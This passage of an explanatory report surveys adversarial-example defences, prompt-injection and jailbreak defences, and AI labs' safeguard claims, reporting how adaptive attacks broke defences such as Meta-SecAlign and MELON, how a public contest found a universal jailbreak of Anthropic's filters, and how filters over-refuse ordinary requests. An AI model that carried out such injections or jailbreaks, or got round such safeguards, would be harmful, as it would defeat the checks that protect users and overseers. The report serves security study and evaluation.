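The last row of the table is the exception. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on adversarial examples until it learned to classify them correctly. Others had tried this before, but Mądry and colleagues began by writing down what a robust network would have to achieve:

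min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where δ stays within the limit ε.

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, L measures how wrong its answer is, and E is the average over pictures. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the allowed change that makes the answer as wrong as possible, and the trainer solves the outer part by choosing weights that keep even that worst answer good. In practice, the trainer attacks each training batch of pictures with PGD, then adjusts the weights to do better on the altered pictures.

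Adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples with large changes made by the one-step method, the networks learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Thermometer encoding had a similar problem. Its designers combined it with adversarial training but used a weak attack, and the resulting network was less robust than one built with adversarial training alone.

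Madry and colleagues made a modest claim for their defence on CIFAR-10, calling its performance "still far from satisfactory". The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. With ordinary training it had reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures, so the defence lowered normal accuracy by about eight percentage points. They released their code and invited others to attack the networks. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed figure in 2018, and AutoAttack lowered the published one by only three points in 2020.

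PGD might still have been missing much worse changes. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended in many different places, but with nearly the same degree of error and no extreme cases. This suggests, but does not prove, that PGD finds changes close to the worst possible. Later attacks did find slightly worse ones. The researchers' figures have held up better than their broader hope that "secure neural networks are within reach".

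The MNIST network learned to resist changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its accuracy dropped steeply for changes slightly larger than that. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes failed attempts to retrain it for larger changes. Training against changes that are small by one measure also gives only limited protection against changes that are small by another.

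### A guarantee with a radius

Randomised smoothing offers a proof of robustness. The classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the standard reference for the version that uses Gaussian noise, random changes that follow a bell curve.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has a probability of at least pA, and every other answer has a probability of at most pB. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the final answer, where

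R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds overlap too much for a 90% majority to disappear. If the majority rises to 99%, the radius grows to 1.16. More noise gives a larger radius for the same majority, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which tends to shrink the majority.

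The guarantee applies to any attack that stays within the radius, including ones not yet invented, and it does not depend on gradients. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of 1.74, nearly three times the example's radius of 0.64. That radius covers a change of only about 3/255 to every value. In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, proved defences were still weaker than adversarial training against large changes to CIFAR-10 pictures.

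The proof also doesn't establish that the answer is right. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the proof can guarantee the answer "dog" throughout the radius. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so users estimate it from a sample of noisy copies of the input. This makes every classification slower and leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

Attackers have exploited the limits of certified defences, which guarantee a classifier's answer only against changes within a set radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", which makes changes that exceed the radius but still look natural. The classifier then certifies a wrong answer. The theorem behind the certificate remains true, because it never covered such changes, but a user who took the certificate to mean that the picture is genuine would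 still be wrong.

### An antivirus program with no limit on the change

Attackers outside the laboratory do not have to keep their changes small. Someone disguising a malicious program can alter as much of the file as they like, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and Wagner pointed out in 2016 that if slightly modified malware passes as harmless, its author "has entirely defeated the malware classifier".

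Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought in early 2019, sold an antivirus program that used machine learning to recognise malware, including malware nobody had seen before. In July 2019 researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that a single technique could make the program accept most of the malicious files they tried, and the files still worked. The company replied that the bypass was not universal and began releasing a fix within days. Owners of DVDs and game consoles with built-in flaws could not get such a quick repair. But the fix did not show how the program would do against other techniques, and few customers could have tested that themselves.

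### Robust accuracy in 2026

Defences on CIFAR-10 have improved, but slowly. Under the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the original adversarially trained network to 44.04% and that of the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison to 59.53%. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for a 2023 model, which it calls state of the art. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists that model as fifth on RobustBench, so the top model must be at least as accurate. Most of the improvement has come from refining adversarial training, with more data and larger networks, rather than replacing it.

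Even so, the 2023 model misclassifies about three in ten images under attack, on a task with tiny images and ten classes. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, none published after 2024, and reports that robust models are still substantially less accurate on unaltered images.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews older defences as ways to protect AI models that accept both pictures and text. It finds that adversarial training still holds up against attacks, but becomes hard to apply as models grow and does not carry over from one threat model to another. It concludes that no existing defence combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability well enough for these models. Users can send them any picture, so a guarantee about changes of 8/255 covers only a small part of what an attacker might try.

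## Published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, 2023 to 2026

Unlike an image classifier, which returns a label, a language model returns text, and companies increasingly give it tools to read email, send money or delete files. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, in which somebody else plants text in a web page, email or file that the system reads. In 2025, OpenAI demonstrated a prompt injection against its own browser agent, in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

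Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by telling the database in advance which part of a query is the command and which is data. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this remedy does not carry over to language models, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two.

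### Four families of defence

The simplest defences add instructions. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Microsoft's researchers claimed that this makes injection harder. Prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. RPO uses an automated search to find wording that makes a model refuse known jailbreaks.

Other designers train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do it for prompt injection. StruQ puts untrusted text in a separate channel and trains the model to follow instructions only from the user's channel. Meta-SecAlign shows the model two answers to the same input, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the injected instructions, and trains it to prefer the first. Meta-SecAlign reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on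 AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with a fixed list of injections.

Filters leave the model unchanged and use a separate detector to check its inputs or outputs. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor screen for prompt injections, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for jailbreaks. The usual weakness of filters is overblocking, which the title of the PIGuard paper says was reduced "for free".

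The last family relies on a secret marker or a hidden test. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably interfered with the task. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. Any action that appears in both runs must have come from the text the agent read rather than from the user. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the method missed almost no attacks, and the MELON paper's title calls MELON a "provable defense".

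### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025 Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published their attacks on these twelve defences. For each defence, they picked whichever of four kinds of attack they thought most likely to work. The first followed gradients, as in the attacks on image classifiers. The second trained an attacking model by trial and error, the third had one AI system propose variations while another scored them, and the fourth used human attackers. In the first three, the attacker learned from each failure before trying again.

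The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel, which had reportedly missed almost no attacks, failed in every case, and the attackers controlled the model about as well as if it had no defence. StruQ and Circuit Breakers also failed every time. Against MELON, the attack succeeded on 76% of tasks when it used no information about the defence and on 95% when it used the published design.

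They tested most of the injection defences on the same AgentDojo tasks, so the defences can be compared. The results below use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The rates are shares of tasks on which an attack eventually succeeded, and the number of tries is the median for those tasks.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
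| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The attacker needed one extra try against Spotlighting. PIGuard did best, but it still failed 71% of the time, and an assistant that used it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as one without it.

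The human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know whether a defence was present. Entrants beat every challenge, although most submissions failed. On GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, for instance, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded.

People and the search program both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all 29, and the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them made separate attempts while the program had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

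### Why the original tests had looked so good

Nasr and colleagues blame two testing habits. Many designers tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, and some had used similar attacks to build the defence. Others ran an automated search for attacks, but usually a general-purpose one that used little computation and was not adapted to the defence.

Automated search was enough to break most image defences, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, and a minor change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. Automated attacks on language models are therefore slow and unreliable, so resisting one is a fairly easy test for a defence to pass. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier. Before them, Zhan and colleagues had bypassed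 eight injection defences in 2025, each more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

The twelve results also have limits. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves large amounts of computing and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue, correctly, that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented chips is not secure in the way a cipher is. But a business protecting something of modest value may be content with a defence that costs more to beat than an attacker could gain, as with CAPTCHAs. The number of tries in the table is only a rough guide to that cost.

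Readers also cannot rank all twelve defences by their attack success rates, because Nasr and colleagues generally tested each defence the way its own paper had. The rates also depend on the underlying model. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested that way would have scored perfectly. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks with GPT-5 Mini undefended, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Those two defences therefore helped on that model, at least against an attacker limited to 800 tries, although Nasr and colleagues expected more tries to overcome them. They also considered filters useful against casual attackers.

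### Replies and retests in 2026

Some of the people who designed StruQ and Meta-SecAlign accepted the result and tried again. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) agree in *SecPO* that adaptive attacks beat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. The team includes David Wagner, who broke image defences with Carlini a decade earlier, and Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design StruQ and then helped Nasr's team attack it.

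They found two faults in the earlier training. It discouraged the model from moving too far from its undefended version, even when reading planted text, although its behaviour there was exactly what needed to change. The new method aims for the answer that the undefended model would have given if nobody had planted anything:

P_ideal(answer | input with injection) = P_undefended(answer | input without injection).

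The right-hand side is easy to calculate during training, because the trainers planted the text themselves and can take it out again.

The other fault was that Meta-SecAlign's training used only weak, fixed attacks. The new model trains on the strongest attacks that a search can find against it, the approach that had worked for Mądry and colleagues on images. An attacker given 800 tries per task succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against the new model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model did about as well as its undefended version on nine tests of ordinary ability. A separate project, *SecOPD* (2026), reported a similar drop in attack success on a different test, from 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign to 9.0%, against an attacker trained to beat the new defence.

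These tests are much better than the ones that produced the 2% figure, but the designers were again testing their own work. Chen and colleagues have also published their model's weights, yet they assume that attackers cannot examine them. They did report some improvement against attacks that use the weights. An attacker who succeeds on one task in eleven can still do a lot of damage to a company whose agents handle thousands of emails.

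Other retests confirmed that defences look stronger against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones, but the gaps were smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found an average success rate of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on one small model. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that revised each injection only six times and learned only whether it had worked. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from zero to 28%. This is lower than the 71% in the table, probably because the attacker had fewer attempts and the model was different. Two members of the team had helped to design PIGuard, which makes the result more credible. The team also found that PIGuard and Protect AI cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, so the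 reduction in overblocking had come with a loss of usefulness.

The attack's success also depended on how much the user left to the agent. It got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user named the action and every detail, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. In the second case, an injection can look like ordinary content, so a filter has little to detect. Yet people want agents largely to hand over jobs without spelling them out.

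By autumn 2026 the models themselves had become much harder to fool. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports on a fixed list of injections that had succeeded in a public contest. They worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But a stronger automated attacker that the researchers built reliably fooled even models that had seemed robust on public tests of this kind. The researchers had switched off Gemini's outer protections and asked for harmless actions, so the result shows whether a model follows planted instructions, not how often real customers would be harmed.

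### "Unlikely to ever be fully solved"

Vendors and officials became more pessimistic as these results accumulated. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* describes an early warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that our understanding of language models was still "in beta". The comparison with SQL injection was alarming but slightly hopeful, because programmers had eventually learned to prevent that attack.

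On 8 December 2025 David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous. He wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He presented this as very possible rather than certain. His argument is based on how current language models work, so it might not apply to a different kind of model. He also told buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

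In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with an agent that can act on web pages. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's security chief described measures to reduce the risk of prompt injection, including a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. Users soon shared examples of successful injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, compared the problem to online scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained an AI attacker to look for injections, found a new class of them, and released a model to users that was trained to resist that class.

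OpenAI now promised to keep raising the cost of an attack and to reduce the risk "materially". Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI gave no figures for the cost or success rate of attacks. In the same post, OpenAI gave more useful advice to users, which was to keep the agent logged out where possible, check what it asks them to confirm, and give it narrow instructions.

### Limiting what a deceived system can do

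Designers can try to limit the harm done when planted text misleads a model. David C recommends using ordinary software to restrict the system's actions, whether or not the model has been misled. He also passes on a rule that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open the owner's private files.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 with researchers from ETH Zurich. The developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", had proposed an earlier version of the idea. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design using a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

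One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but it has no tools, so it cannot send anything. Planted text can deceive the second model, but it can't add a step to the program the first model has already written.

The text could still make the second model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from. Before the reminder goes out, ordinary software checks the recipient against a policy. If the address came from an untrusted email and the user has not approved it, the software can block the message or ask the user.

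*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states that untrusted data may affect which of the program's existing branches the agent follows but cannot introduce a new action, and that every action must satisfy the policy. This guarantee does not depend on anyone recognising an attack.

CaMeL makes agents less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the CaMeL designers' own figures, in which the defended agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and the models had to process nearly three times as much text. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. Somebody must also write and maintain the policies, and users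 who have to approve too many actions may stop reading the requests.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the first model can't write the program without reading the list, which might contain planted text. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got round this by having the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A deceptive page could not add an action to the plan, but it could trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, such as clicking on a malicious advertisement.

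The CaMeL paper acknowledges other gaps in the defence. CaMeL protects actions, but a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary that the user believes. The paper also demonstrates two indirect ways private information could leak, and it states that prompt injection is not yet solved.

Another gap appears when several agents work together. Each agent treats the one that calls it as its user, so untrusted text can turn into a trusted request as it passes between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and got it to send job applicants' details to an outsider. Attacks on such systems had succeeded only 0.2% of the time on their wider benchmark, an average that hid this gap in the guarantee.

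Designs like CaMeL have not yet faced adaptive tests as severe as those that broke the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out because its design would have blocked most of their attacks, and they said a fair test would need tasks in which the plan depends partly on what the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can use for each task. Attacks had succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But they used one attack on one weak model, and they work for a company that builds security products on the same principle. They acknowledge that the rate may be low as much because their attack was poor as because Progent is effective.

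Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, which reduced successful attacks on their benchmark to zero. This made the agents less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models they tried. The loss of usefulness from this kind of guarantee may therefore shrink as models improve.

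## What AI labs claimed for their safeguards, 2023 to May 2026

Companies that sell chatbots also make claims about their safeguards, usually when they release a model. In 2023 OpenAI described GPT-4's safety with a percentage. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting how many hours people had spent attacking a safeguard and what the attackers had found.

### GPT-4 and the 82% figure

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and described it on the launch page, *GPT-4* (2023), as "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in internal tests.

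This claim gave the size of the improvement but not the remaining failure rate. GPT-4 would answer 9 of every 100 forbidden requests if GPT-3.5 answered 50, but about 1 if GPT-3.5 answered 5. Readers could find the rates only in a chart in OpenAI's system card, the document an AI lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The chart showed how often each model misbehaved on prompts chosen to be difficult.

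The figure did not measure whether somebody could get an answer by repeatedly rewriting a refused request, or how dangerous the remaining answers were. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%, so OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 followed its policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. OpenAI had tested the safeguards mainly in English and warned that they might work less well in other languages.

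To refute the 82% figure, somebody would have had to repeat OpenAI's internal test and get a different result. Jailbreaking GPT-4 on the day of its release would not have been enough.

### Filters trained from written rules

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report flaws in their products. In August 2024 Anthropic extended the practice to universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock a wide range of blocked requests. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

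Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it was most worried about people with little training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people would need dozens of answers over weeks or months and could not tell which ones were wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a project with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, assuming that success on one question does not change the chance of success on the next. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because the technique that unlocks one answer also unlocks the others.

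Sharma and colleagues built a defence consisting of two filters, also called safeguard classifiers. They first wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic's post announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model not trained to refuse then writes many requests on each subject, with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. The researchers add harmless requests so that the filters learn what to let through. To cover a new danger, they can change the list of subjects and generate new examples.

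One filter checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a threshold, the filter stops the answer at once.

A single high score is enough to stop an answer, so the filter should learn from the highest score so far. Training it only on that score was unstable, however, because each example then taught it about just one token. Sharma and colleagues therefore changed the score used in training gradually:

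training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far.

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak worked on all ten. Anthropic announced that participants had spent more than 3,000 hours trying, which was the low end of an estimate from usage logs. The central estimate was 4,720 hours.

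The result depends on what counts as an answer. An AI grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards and gave points for the details they shared. An answer passed if it earned at least half the points of an unguarded answer, and nine reports had passing answers to at least seven of the ten questions. If answers had to be as detailed as unguarded ones, no report had more than five that passed. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that gets highly detailed answers to "the vast majority" of questions, so they could fairly say that nobody had found one, though a definition that required only half the detail on most of the questions would have counted nine.

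Another report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this because the filter itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of filters, although an attacker would still have received the text.

The prototype was also far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. Anthropic built a more practical version with smaller filters and a new list of rules about chemical weapons. It tested this version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, some designed to get past filters. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. The filters increased the computation needed by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a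 sample of 5,000, an increase that could have been due to chance.

The announcement therefore combined results from two systems. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the one that refused nearly half of all requests, while the practical one had undergone only an automated test. Anthropic explained this, but a reader who remembered only the headline figures could easily have thought they all came from one system.

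### A week in public

On 3 February 2025, the day it announced these results, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by its filters. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and ran for a week. Two days after the challenge opened, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

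Anthropic counted 339 people who got past at least the first question. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. On 9 February Jan Leike of Anthropic announced the first success and said "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found" (The Decoder, 2025). By 13 February the company had concluded that one of the four entrants, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. It judged a second entry borderline because the entrant had supplied parts of one answer and had to rework the technique for some questions. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

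The filter was broken within seven days of the announcement. The earlier search report still held for the 183 participants and the prototype, but not for this kind of filter in general.

Anthropic had warned in its post that the filters "may not prevent every universal jailbreak", but had said that those that got through would take far more effort to find. The claim about effort held up better. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four winners each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. For most models without such filters, people could find a working universal jailbreak by searching the internet.

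The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them.

Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks produced poorer answers than an unguarded model. This was true for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbreak answers scored 4.8 points and the unguarded model's answers scored 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that entrants had probably moved on as soon as they passed a level. Their scores therefore do not show how much detail the same jailbreaks could have produced.

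### From "robust" to "significant obstacles"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the filters, as part of a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable and applied the protections as a precaution.

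The policy required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Read literally, that is close to an absolute claim. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted the requirement as a duty to identify the likeliest routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in their way. An easy and reliable jailbreak would show that the safeguards failed under either reading, but a few difficult ones would be compatible with the second. Anthropic explained its interpretation and acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly.

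"Significant" is vague, but the report also included a forecast that outsiders could compare with events. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. Herley wanted people to name this kind of condition in advance.

The launch statements also limited what the protections covered. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* excluded non-universal jailbreaks and single, commonly available facts, and called the question of which protections to use "far from solved". According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the filters at first covered only biological weapons, and the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". The "Level 3" label therefore did not grade the model's behaviour in general.

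Much of the evidence came from people attacking earlier filters. The product's filters were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. They blocked 98.3% of a fixed set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype.

Anthropic also relied on being able to repair the filters quickly. In one experiment, it trained a filter on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, testing took another hour or two, and installation could take days. The repair also raised the share of harmless questions that the filter wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of biology questions.

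### What the bounties paid for

Before the launch, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the unreleased filters. That July, OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same amount for a universal jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer.

OpenAI and Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak slightly differently. OpenAI's top prize required one prompt that worked on all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, each time from a new chat. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. Anthropic accepted a strategy that an attacker could adapt a little from one question to the next. A report from OpenAI that nobody had found a universal jailbreak would therefore rule out less than the same report from Anthropic.

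A bounty invites people to look for flaws, so offering one is not a claim that the system is secure. Schneier had objected that prizes paid experts too little. Anthropic calculated that its top reward after the launch, $26,000, would pay a skilled person $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. By February 2026 it had raised the maximum to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people a month were taking part. But people who fail still earn little or nothing.

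Anthropic requires participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, as the music industry did with the winners of its watermark challenge in 2000. Secrecy is easier to justify for instructions about weapons than for watermarks on songs, but it means outsiders depend largely on Anthropic to learn how many breaks people have found and how serious they were.

OpenAI promised to keep making attacks on its Atlas browser harder but, unlike Anthropic in its forecast about public jailbreaks, gave no number against which to check the claim.

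### The successor of January 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked Anthropic's previous generation of filters. They found that judging requests and answers separately could cause the filters to miss harmful answers. The new system looks at the request and answer together.

It also costs much less to run. A small calculation called a linear probe reads the numbers that the guarded model produces internally as it writes. These numbers already exist, so the probe adds almost no computing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system then combines the two scores:

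final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score.

The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got at least half the detail of an unguarded answer on more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it did so on all eight. The universal jailbreaks in the table are those that participants found in the main tests.

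| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious flaws found | Universal jailbreaks | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

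The saving in cost is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the second one in the table, its testers would still have found one serious flaw or none nearly half the time. If it were no better than the previous generation, they would have done so about 12% of the time. These calculations simplify by treating every attempt as an independent trial. The guarded models also differed between tests, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards.

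Anthropic's announcement, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a refusal rate 87% lower than the original system's, down from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. The drop from the previous generation in the table is about a third, and both intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one.

The main security claim was again that testers had searched for a universal jailbreak and found none, this time in an estimated 1,736 hours. If such jailbreaks took an average of 580 hours to find, or about fifteen weeks of full-time work, the testers would still have had a 5% chance of finding none. Their result is therefore good evidence against jailbreaks that a skilled person could find in a few days, but weak evidence against ones that would take several months.

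The third system in the table shows why such reports need careful reading. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives figures that match this system and states that "no attack on this system" had got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. A footnote in the later paper reports that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The earlier abstract's statement could still be true of the bounty participants, but it was too broad as a claim about all attacks. The later abstract uses almost the same sentence about the final system.

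The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described the January result as the first time Anthropic's approach had let no universal jailbreak through. But the earlier exercise with 183 people had also found none, over more hours, and the public found one soon afterwards. CNAS also noted that narrower jailbreaks remained and that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method in February 2026.

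### The forecast and the missing filters

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its forecast about public jailbreaks had held easily, because it knew of no universal jailbreak for the ASL-3 filters that had become public since May 2025. It was less sure about jailbreaks that circulated privately. The firms it paid to watch criminal forums had found none, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have had access to the places where such jailbreaks were shared.

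Bounty hunters and outside testers had found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had taken longer to fix them than it had hoped. It was still working on the most recent. It had also put less emphasis on reviewing conversations afterwards, one of the extra layers described in 2025, because the results had not been useful enough.

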